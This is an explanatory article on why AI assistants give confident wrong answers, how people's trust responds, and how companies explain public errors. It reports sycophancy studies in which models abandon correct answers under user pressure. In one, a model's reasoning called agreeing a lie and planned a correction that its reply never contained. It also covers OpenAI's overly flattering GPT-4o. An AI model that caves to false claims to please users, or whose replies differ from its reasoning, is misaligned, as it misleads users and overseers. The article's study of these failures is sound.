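The most likely cause is outdated information. A model is trained on text written before a certain date and has no clock. Unless the product supplies today's date and the model uses it, the model may answer as if it were still the year its training text treats as current. AI Overviews also draw on search results, so web pages from 2025 could have led to the same mistake. Firstpost gives no explanation from Google, so the cause remains a guess.

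The overview did not contradict itself, because both of its sentences follow from the premise that the year is 2025. But it conflicted with AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, which Firstpost found did not make the error when asked the same question.

### Giving way under pressure

ChatGPT's voice mode stuck to a wrong answer. Researchers have more often studied the opposite failure, which they call sycophancy, in which a model drops a right answer because the user disagrees.

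In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. Every model gave way, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news report carried by Global Issues. Some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

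*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. These figures imply that the models gave up about a quarter of their correct answers at the first objection and about a third in total.

Some press coverage makes the result sound worse than it was. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, writes that "eight out of 10 changed their responses" after mild disagreement or plausible fabrications, but the figure describes when the concessions came, not how common they were. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model "gave up on providing correct answers", although the models kept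 most of their correct answers. None of these articles gives results for individual models, so readers can't tell whether some assistants resisted pressure much better than others.

Leona Verdadero, the study's lead author at UNESCO, told Kitson that models abandon facts they have just stated correctly because they "are incentivised to agree with their user". The usual explanation is that the people whose ratings guide training tend to like answers that agree with them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. It also describes later research that traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it was too flattering. Researchers still disagree about how much the ratings are to blame, as the title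 of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests.

There is better evidence that models often give way without losing the right answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who firmly believed something false and made a new argument on every turn, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly replied that they detect metal and held that position for several turns, but agreed with the user on turn 12. Its visible reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the right position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave way.

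The table below shows how many of 100 conversations about false factual claims had ended in collapse, meaning that the model asserted the false claim outright, by turn 5 and by turn 25. The totals include the few cases, shown in the first column, in which the model's first reply already lacked the right fact.

| Model | Lacked the fact at the start | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
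| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the turn-5 column, which covers four objections, better reflects ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have biased its own result. A human who labelled 100 replies agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time.

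Some models change their answers much less often when the questioning is gentler. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested three ways for users to question an answer in a follow-up. On answerable questions, the GPT and Claude models kept at least 98% of their correct answers, while the DeepSeek model kept 57% to 69%.

How assistants rank by how easily they give way also depends heavily on the wording of the objection. Huang and Zhang compared a fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion with a mild challenge that named no alternative. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after the opinion than after being asked again, but only 5 points more often after the challenge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 points for the opinion and 15 for the challenge. Across ten models, susceptibility to stated opinions had almost no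 correlation with susceptibility to bare challenges.

### What a reversal tells the user

When an assistant changes its answer, a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether it has corrected an error or given up a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* calls the first kind of change "progressive" and the second "regressive". The UNESCO study challenged only correct answers, so it could find regressive changes but not progressive ones.

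In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four small open models and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, was initially right on 66% of 1,000 questions. When it could write only a few sentences before answering again, it dropped 8% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. When it could write about ten times as much, it dropped 14% of its right answers but fixed 43% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

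Whether an objection helps on average depends on three numbers. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Objecting therefore helps only when the starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%. The model started below it, so objecting raised its accuracy.

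The same formula shows why a changed answer is less likely to be an improvement when the assistant is more accurate to begin with. In Lee's test, Qwen3-4B made about 147 corrections and 90 surrenders, so about 62% of the switches between right and wrong were improvements. If a model with the same *c* and *k* were initially right 95% of the time, objecting to 1,000 answers would produce about 22 corrections and 129 surrenders. Only one switch in seven would be an improvement, and accuracy would fall by about 11 points. A better model would probably have better values of *c* and *k* too, but they would have to improve a lot to offset having so few wrong answers to correct.

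Other small models do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model dropped about 42% of their right answers when challenged and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, objecting would make these models more accurate overall only if they were initially right less than about a quarter of the time. The difference may come from the models, the objections or the length of the replies.

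Users can learn little from the tone of a reply about whether the assistant has corrected a mistake, made a new one or kept its answer. OLMo-2, another of the models that Lee tested, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but dropped only 20% of its right answers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples from students' chats with ChatGPT, including an apology "for any confusion" followed by an answer that contradicted the previous one.

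New working is a somewhat better sign that a changed answer is right. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. But written working could also help a model stick to a wrong answer when challenged. A model's initial confidence is not a reliable guide either. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

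In the one test of telling a model to keep its answer, Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. The instruction made no measurable difference when replies were short.

### Does seeing inconsistency help people?

Inconsistency could damage trust in an assistant that is usually right, or it could lead people to check its answers. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant then read one to three passages from an AI assistant and answered questions about them. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany.

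Participants who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also did slightly better on the comprehension questions, after adjusting for factors such as how many of the passages were correct. One participant said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information", while another concluded, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Comprehension improved when people read two passages but not when they read three.

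When the AI's passages all gave the same answer and it differed from the participant's first answer, 54 of 57 people switched to the AI's answer in their final response, including 18 of the 19 who had been right to begin with. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

This apparent scepticism was not selective. People switched to the majority answer about as often when it was wrong (11 of 16) as when it was right (27 of 38), so seeing the disagreement protected some people from a false answer but kept a similar proportion of others from a true one. These numbers are small. The experiment shows that inconsistency makes people rely less on an assistant, but it can't show whether inconsistency leads them to check elsewhere, because the researchers did not let participants look anything up.

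Later studies also found that inconsistency reduces reliance without ending it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants relied on an assistant's inconsistent answers about 62% of the time, significantly less than on its consistent ones. The figure was 57% among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identified contradictions within an assistant's explanations as one feature likely to affect reliance.

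Swoopes and colleagues showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, a single answer to a question and sets of ten answers to it. Seeing ten answers instead of one had no significant effect on trust, though a study that small could easily miss an effect. In interviews, some participants said they used agreement among the ten answers as a check. One said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety of answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

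Users can reasonably treat disagreement between an assistant's answers as a warning. Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues had it abstain whenever two attempts disagreed. A user can do something similar by asking the question again in a new conversation. Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker test, because the assistant tends to repeat its earlier answer, and objecting to that answer puts pressure on the assistant to change it.

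Agreement among an assistant's answers is less informative than disagreement, because an assistant can repeat the same mistake. A majority vote among GPT-4's ten answers to the puzzle would have chosen Keira, which was wrong, and ChatGPT's voice mode gave the same wrong count of the e's in "seventeen" every time.

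## How much trust does a confident error cost?

Researchers measure how much an error reduces trust by showing it to some people and not to others. In such experiments, people rely less on the assistant after they notice an error, sometimes for the rest of the session. But people miss many confident errors, and two experiments from 2026 suggest that they react less to the errors they notice than the evidence warrants.

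### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments predate ChatGPT and concern statistical forecasts. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how successful each applicant would be compared with classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results for 15 applicants, some made 15 predictions and saw their own results, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants.

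The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Their average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human, although the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that tested it. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors called this pattern algorithm aversion.

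Part of the lost confidence was reasonable. The model's predictions in the admissions task were off by about 23 percentile places on average, and relying on them would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10. Participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, so they may well have expected better. Those who saw only its results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who saw no results. They were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but most made the mistake of relying on their own predictions, which were worse than the model's.

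Later research qualifies the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is closer to how people use AI assistants, since they can edit an answer or keep only part of it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which people favoured algorithms over human judgement. Algorithm aversion therefore depends on the conditions, and the 2015 conditions differ from a chat with an assistant in an important way, because the model gave a number that was nearly always somewhat wrong, while a confident error is a false statement from a system that seemed sure.

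### Five confident errors in a betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied that kind of error with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the answer was right and how much they had won or lost. The researchers had used ChatGPT to invent questions that lacked key information, so nobody could know the answers or look them up, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

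For the control group, the system's confidence was a good clue throughout to whether its answer was right. The system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly.

Another group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more ordinary questions. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and 78% of their bets were right, compared with 89%. After the five errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2 cents. By comparing participants' bets with their own earlier ones, the researchers estimated that the errors reduced the average bet by 1.4 cents.

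For a third group, the five unusual answers were right but had confidence between 10% and 40%. This reduced bets much less than the confident errors did, although bets were still significantly lower than in the control group. Earnings fell to 4.2 cents per question, nearly as low as after the confident errors. A system with too little confidence in its correct answers can therefore cost users almost as much money as one with too much confidence in its wrong answers, though it loses less of their trust.

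Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors. The table shows the estimated change in their bets, their earnings from question 19 onwards, and how they bet on the last 20 questions.

| Confident errors | People | Change in bet (cents) | Earnings per question (cents) | Average bet, last 20 (cents) | Bets right, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 5.3 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 88% |
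| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 84% |

One error produced no statistically significant drop in bets, but three did. A single error may still do harm, because the one-error group had only 27 people and the best estimate is a loss of half a cent. Beyond five errors, bets did not fall further, though earnings did.

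The drop in bets lasted through the final 20 questions, when people who had seen five confident errors bet 5.3 cents, against 6.8 cents in the control group. But by then they were right 90% of the time, almost as often as the control group, so most of what they lost on these questions came from betting too little on judgements that were usually correct. The lower figure of 78% probably includes the five confident errors, on which people bet badly.

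The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the system's answers, because participants could also win by betting that an answer was wrong. They more directly measure how much people trusted the confidence figure. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, also found that some people's trust stayed below its original level even after the chatbot corrected its own error.

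Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. Two further groups of 31 people each saw a mixture of trivia and maths questions, but the confident errors were all on one kind. Bets then fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over, even though the game labelled each question as trivia or maths.

Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The AI was simulated, the questions were invented, and participants knew that researchers were observing them. Nobody could lose more than ten cents on a question, and the average session lasted under seven minutes. Someone who uses an assistant occasionally might regain trust more easily between uses after an error.

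Two other features of the game probably made the errors more damaging to trust than they would be in ordinary use. Before the confident errors, every answer with a confidence above 55% had been right, so the errors broke a rule that had never failed. Most assistants don't give users such a rule, because their right and wrong answers sound equally sure. The game also revealed every error immediately, while an assistant's user may never learn that an answer was wrong.

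### Errors that people don't notice

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nobody pointed out the AI's errors. The 126 participants had to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

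After ten practice photographs, with no feedback on who had been right, only 11 of the 42 people working with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was appropriate. Ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Over the next 30 photographs, however, people with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice more often than people with the well-calibrated one. Advice from the overconfident AI raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the well-calibrated AI. Misplaced confidence made the AI less useful without measurably reducing people's trust in it. This may help explain why about half of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed reported no change in trust.

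In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice round. Of the 42 people with the overconfident AI, 31 recognised the problem. Their trust in the accuracy of its predictions was about 15% lower than in the first experiment. They followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than before.

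Some loss of trust makes sense when people learn that a system is less reliable than it appears. But participants' trust in the AI's accuracy also fell when they learned that it was underconfident, meaning its answers were better than its confidence suggested. Trust did not fall significantly when they learned that the AI was well calibrated, even though that AI was right equally often and they got the same feedback about it. People seem to have treated inaccurate confidence figures as a sign of bad answers. A warning that an assistant sounds too sure could therefore make some users reject its correct answers too.

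The experiments with bets and photographs differ on how much confident errors reduce trust because one revealed the errors and the other at first did not. An error reduces trust mainly when the user discovers it. An undetected error may do more harm, because the user still trusts the assistant and acts on the false answer.

### How people generalise from an error

When users notice an error, how much trust they lose depends on what they think it reveals about the assistant's other answers. The kind of error seems to matter. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 18% of comments on hallucinations expressed distrust, compared with 9% of comments on other factual errors.

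For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. Someone who saw a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, would probably not change their view of its arithmetic.

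The researchers then trained a program on these examples to predict when people would change their estimates. The average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may overstate how often people change their estimates in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately collected many pairs of questions likely to change people's minds. The gap between the figures is more informative, and it matches a pattern in the answers people gave. In one example, the program predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but that a wrong answer probably would.

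*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains why failing at an easy task might matter more than failing at a hard one. When people judge each other, they assume that someone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Suppose a strong student gets an easy question wrong 2% of the time and a weak student gets it wrong 20% of the time. On a hard question, the strong student fails 60% of the time and the weak student 90%. A teacher meets a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the student fails the easy question, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to about 9%. If they fail the hard question, it falls only to 40%.

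This reasoning goes wrong if the tasks that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5). It got 82% right, and its success rate was almost unrelated to how many people had failed each problem. Participants still expected it to do much worse on the problems that people found hard.

Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered participants' expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one. The published estimates imply an extra drop of about five percentage points for a typical easy failure, roughly half the difference when participants judged another person. People therefore apply human standards to AI, but less strongly than to each other. Current models are far better at maths than GPT-3.5, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about people than about which problems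 are difficult for AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData. They found pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as more reasonable than the other. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is a more reasonable failure than advice about baby food.

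The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents either reasonable or unreasonable failures. Trust fell 75% more among those who saw the unreasonable failures. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable failures. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3%. That is about 6 people compared with 15, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

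Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake because most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, but participants saw only failures and couldn't have known that. Equally useless answers can also differ as evidence about the system. An assistant that confuses car seats with baby food might well have more serious problems than one that confuses buying with installing. The experiment is good evidence that strange errors reduce trust more, but weaker evidence that this reaction is a mistake. It also tested irrelevant answers, and false answers that sound relevant might have a different effect.

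The same way of thinking can lead people to trust an AI too much after it succeeds at something hard. In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should attempt a maths problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was better at hard problems and the person at easy ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box". Making an assistant seem human may therefore encourage people to expect it to succeed and fail as a person would.

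### Do the experiments of 2026 agree?

Anthis and colleagues tested the idea about easy failures directly and did not confirm it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning 50 cents for each success.

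More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen easy failures (23 cents) and people who had seen hard failures (25 cents).

This result conflicts less with that of Dreyfuss and Raux than it appears to. With a 50-cent prize, an extra drop of five percentage points in the expected chance of success would be worth only 2.5 cents, a difference the experiment was not precise enough to rule out. Participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall significantly more after easy failures, so their opinions may have changed more than their bids.

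Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen it fail at five easy tasks bid significantly less than those who had seen it fail at five hard ones. Others showed no such difference, perhaps because people who follow AI have already learned that it can fail at simple things. If so, such failures would damage trust less as more people become familiar with AI, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

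The bids also changed surprisingly little with the number of errors. A try at a 50-cent prize is worth about 45 cents if the tool succeeds nine times in ten, and 25 cents if it succeeds five times in ten. On average, participants bid less than that for both tools, about 27 cents for the first and 21 cents for the second, a difference of only 6 cents. They may have bid low from the start because they doubted their own instructions, but in that case their bids should still have fallen in proportion, from 27 cents to about 15.

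*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similarly weak reaction. The 240 participants worked with a scripted AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and estimated the AI's accuracy as they went. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should change a belief.

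This can be consistent with algorithm aversion, in which a few errors drive people away, because the experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and his co-authors recorded a single choice between an algorithm and a human, which even a small loss of confidence can change. Biswas and his co-authors recorded gradual changes in belief after both successes and failures. Someone could revise their opinion of an assistant too slowly and still abandon it too soon, if they had only slightly preferred it at first.

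As in the betting game, people in the newer experiment carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. When they ended one task believing that the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they started the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks, but here its accuracy on one task was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the next.

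These experiments differ from ordinary use. Biswas and his co-authors scripted their AI's answers, and Anthis and colleagues deliberately introduced the tool's errors. Controlling the errors let the researchers measure their effect precisely, but the participants had no history with the system and no work of their own at stake. Dewey was a real product, but its failures had happened to other people. None of the experiments followed regular users of an assistant such as ChatGPT for weeks to see how much they relied on it after it misled them.

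Some evidence suggests that distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people blamed chatbots in general when one behaved immorally, and that this spillover was stronger for AI than for humans. If factual errors have the same effect, an assistant's mistakes could also reduce trust in its competitors, but neither study tested false answers from a chatbot.

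## How do AI companies explain their assistants' errors?

When an error becomes public, people have to guess how reliable the assistant's other answers are, and the company usually explains the error in a way that encourages one guess. A forged screenshot is no evidence about the assistant's reliability, and a wrong answer to a bizarre question is little evidence about its answers to ordinary ones. But if the company trained or tested the assistant badly, many other answers may be wrong too.

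Most explanations fall into six types. A company may say that the question was rare or odd, that the evidence of the error was fake or unrepresentative, that a source was wrong, that one component, version or employee was at fault, or that the product is still experimental. It may also admit that it made a mistake and describe what it has changed. Many statements combine several of these.

Two theories from public relations research help classify these explanations. William Benoit's image repair theory lists five broad responses to an accusation: denying it or shifting the blame, evading responsibility (for example, by calling the harm an accident), making the offence seem less serious, correcting the problem, and admitting fault. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory bases the choice of response on how much responsibility the public assigns to the organization. The public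 assigns little if the organization is itself a victim, for example of a false rumour, more if it had an accident, and most if it could have prevented the harm. Coombs advises organizations to apologize and compensate more as this responsibility grows, and notes that a history of similar crises increases it.

The blame a company can expect therefore depends partly on whether it calls an error a forgery, a bug or a bad decision. Both theories are about reputation, so an explanation that succeeds by their standards can still be false.

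| Main type | Case | Date | Explanation | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare question | Google's rock and glue answers | May 2024 | Odd searches, jokes as sources, some forged screenshots | More than a dozen technical changes |
| Unrepresentative evidence | Google's liver-test answers | January 2026 | Most health answers are accurate, but some lack context | Some summaries removed |
| Wrong source | Google's answers on choosing a doctor by race | July 2026 | "Particular web pages" | Promise to improve |
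| Component | Anthropic's degraded answers | August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Fixes and new tests |
| Component | Google's reply to "disregard" | May 2026 | AI Overviews misread some searches | Promise of a fix |
| Employee | Grok on South Africa | May 2025 | "Unauthorized modification" | Published instructions, promised reviews and monitoring |
| Experimental product | Apple's false news alerts | January 2025 | Beta feature, improvements to come | Suspension for news apps |
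| Admitted mistake | OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o | April–May 2025 | Too much weight on user feedback, testers' doubts overruled | Withdrawal, new launch rules |
| Admitted mistake | Anthropic's Claude Code | March–April 2026 | A wrong trade-off, a bug and a harmful instruction | Reversals, usage limits reset |

These are chosen cases, so the table can't show how common each type is. They either attracted press coverage or were ones the company decided to write about, and errors that companies didn't respond to are missing. A systematic study would start from a complete list of incidents and have several people classify each response independently. No such study seems to have been published.

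### Rare questions

Google first said the glue and rock answers came from "generally very uncommon queries", as Roytburg (2024) reported in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*. In a longer account at the end of May 2024, Google wrote that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. This claim is plausible, and outsiders could check it because Google referred readers to Google Trends, its public tool for seeing how interest in a search changes over time.

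Errors in overviews could still be common even if each search that produces one is rare. A million different odd questions, each asked once a day, add up to a million searches a day. To show that errors were unusual, Google would have had to publish the share of wrong answers in a representative sample of searches. It wrote only that its tests had found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already showed above its results, and it gave no accuracy figure for either.

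The only precise number in Google's account is for content policy violations, which it found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, among other things. An overview that gives the wrong opening year for a museum doesn't violate them, so the number doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong.

Google's listed fixes included better detection of nonsensical searches, so that no overview would appear for them. But within a year, in 2025, users found that they could invent a phrase, add the word "meaning", and get a confident definition. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes an overview that explained the made-up phrase "you can't lick a badger twice" as an idiom about not fooling the same person again. When the outlet tried "milk the thunder", the overview cited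 an article that discussed only "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk". A Google spokesperson, Meghann Farnsworth, acknowledged that "nonsensical prompts" were still likely to produce strange overviews.

Farnsworth replied candidly but treated the question as the problem. It is sensible for people who hear an unfamiliar phrase to ask whether it is a real idiom, and an invented meaning serves them badly.

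Google's argument that such questions are rare is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the rock answer that most AI Overviews are absurd. Google made the argument again in April 2026 in response to Oumi's analysis, where it was more justified because the test questions were unusually hard.

### Forged screenshots and unrepresentative examples

Fake screenshots of Google's AI Overviews circulated in May 2024. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot. Google wrote that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. "Those AI Overviews never appeared," it stated. This is simple denial in Benoit's terms, and in Coombs's it makes Google partly a victim.

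Google advised people who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This is a weak test because Google was removing some overviews at the time, and overviews change from one search to the next. When Straight Arrow News repeated its search for "milk the thunder", Google showed entirely different sources. A genuine error may therefore be impossible to reproduce an hour later, and only Google's records could distinguish it from a fake. Google published neither those records nor a count of the fakes. Its denial of the three dangerous answers is more credible than its vague claim about numbers, because the denial is specific enough to be embarrassing if false.

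The Guardian found misleading health advice in Google's AI Overviews, including ranges for liver blood tests that did not account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Nobody disputed that the answers were real. Doctors feared that these ranges would lead people with liver disease to think they were healthy and delay treatment. On 11 January 2026, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the overviews for two such searches, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removal two days later.

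Google told Gizmodo that the "vast majority" of its overviews on topics like health were accurate. It said its clinicians had reviewed the newspaper's examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That wording allows for some inaccurate answers, but Google did not say how many. The same statement appears in Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. It does not include the clinicians' verdict on any single answer, so outsiders couldn't check the review.

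The clinicians may well have been right about the liver tests, since the ranges could have been correct for many adults. The defence seems harder to apply to another of the newspaper's examples, an overview's advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food, because doctors often recommend the opposite.

Google also declined to discuss individual removals, so it corrected the problem without acknowledging it. The correction was narrow at first, and searches for "LFT reference range" (LFT is short for liver function tests) still produced an overview, according to Business Standard. Google had told the Guardian that it left overviews on other medical topics in place because they linked to well-known, reputable sources. But an overview can misstate a reputable source, and in Oumi's sample, the cited passages did not support about a third of the overviews' claims.

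The same type of fault had occurred before. In its May 2024 account, Google said it had "strong guardrails" for health and announced further restrictions on when health overviews would appear.

### Wrong sources

An explanation that blames a source is often the easiest to verify, because AI Overviews show links. The rock answer did come from satire, republished on a geological software company's website, and the glue answer did come from a forum. Google concluded that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other products do, because they draw on top search results. It attributed their errors to misread searches or web pages, or to a shortage of good information.

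An executive made a similar argument in February 2025 about an advertisement in which Gemini helped a Wisconsin cheese seller write a product description. The description claimed that Gouda accounts for 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. When Nate Hake, a travel blogger, pointed out that this was false, the executive replied that it was not a hallucination because Gemini was "grounded in the web". Several websites did repeat the figure, so the reply plausibly explained where the error came from, but the figure was still false.

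It is reasonable to distinguish errors an assistant invents from errors it repeats from a bad source, because engineers fix them in different ways and the publisher of false information bears some of the blame for its spread. But the assistant, or the search system that supplies it, selected the source, and the summary often removes the clues that would have warned a reader. When an overview repeats a Reddit joke as cooking advice, for example, readers don't see the thread that would have shown them it was a joke.

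Restricting one kind of source also doesn't prevent the same error from coming through another. In June 2024, after Google had limited its use of satire and forum posts, The Verge reported that a search for how much glue to put on pizza produced the same advice again, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Reporters at Fortune tried similar searches and got no overview, and Roytburg suggests that Google may have noticed and stepped in.

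In July 2026, Google briefly explained on X why its AI Overviews had responded in different styles to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?". Katie Miller, a political adviser and podcaster, had called the result "peak woke". Google said the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", and that Gemini did not respond that way when asked directly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) quotes the exchange.

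Google's explanation is plausible, because two searches that differ by one word can bring up different pages, and a model that summarises each set separately won't necessarily produce consistent summaries. But Google's use of "seems" suggests that it had not finished looking into the problem when it replied, and it did not name the pages. The complaint was also more about unequal treatment than about a false statement, so identifying a source could explain the difference without justifying it.

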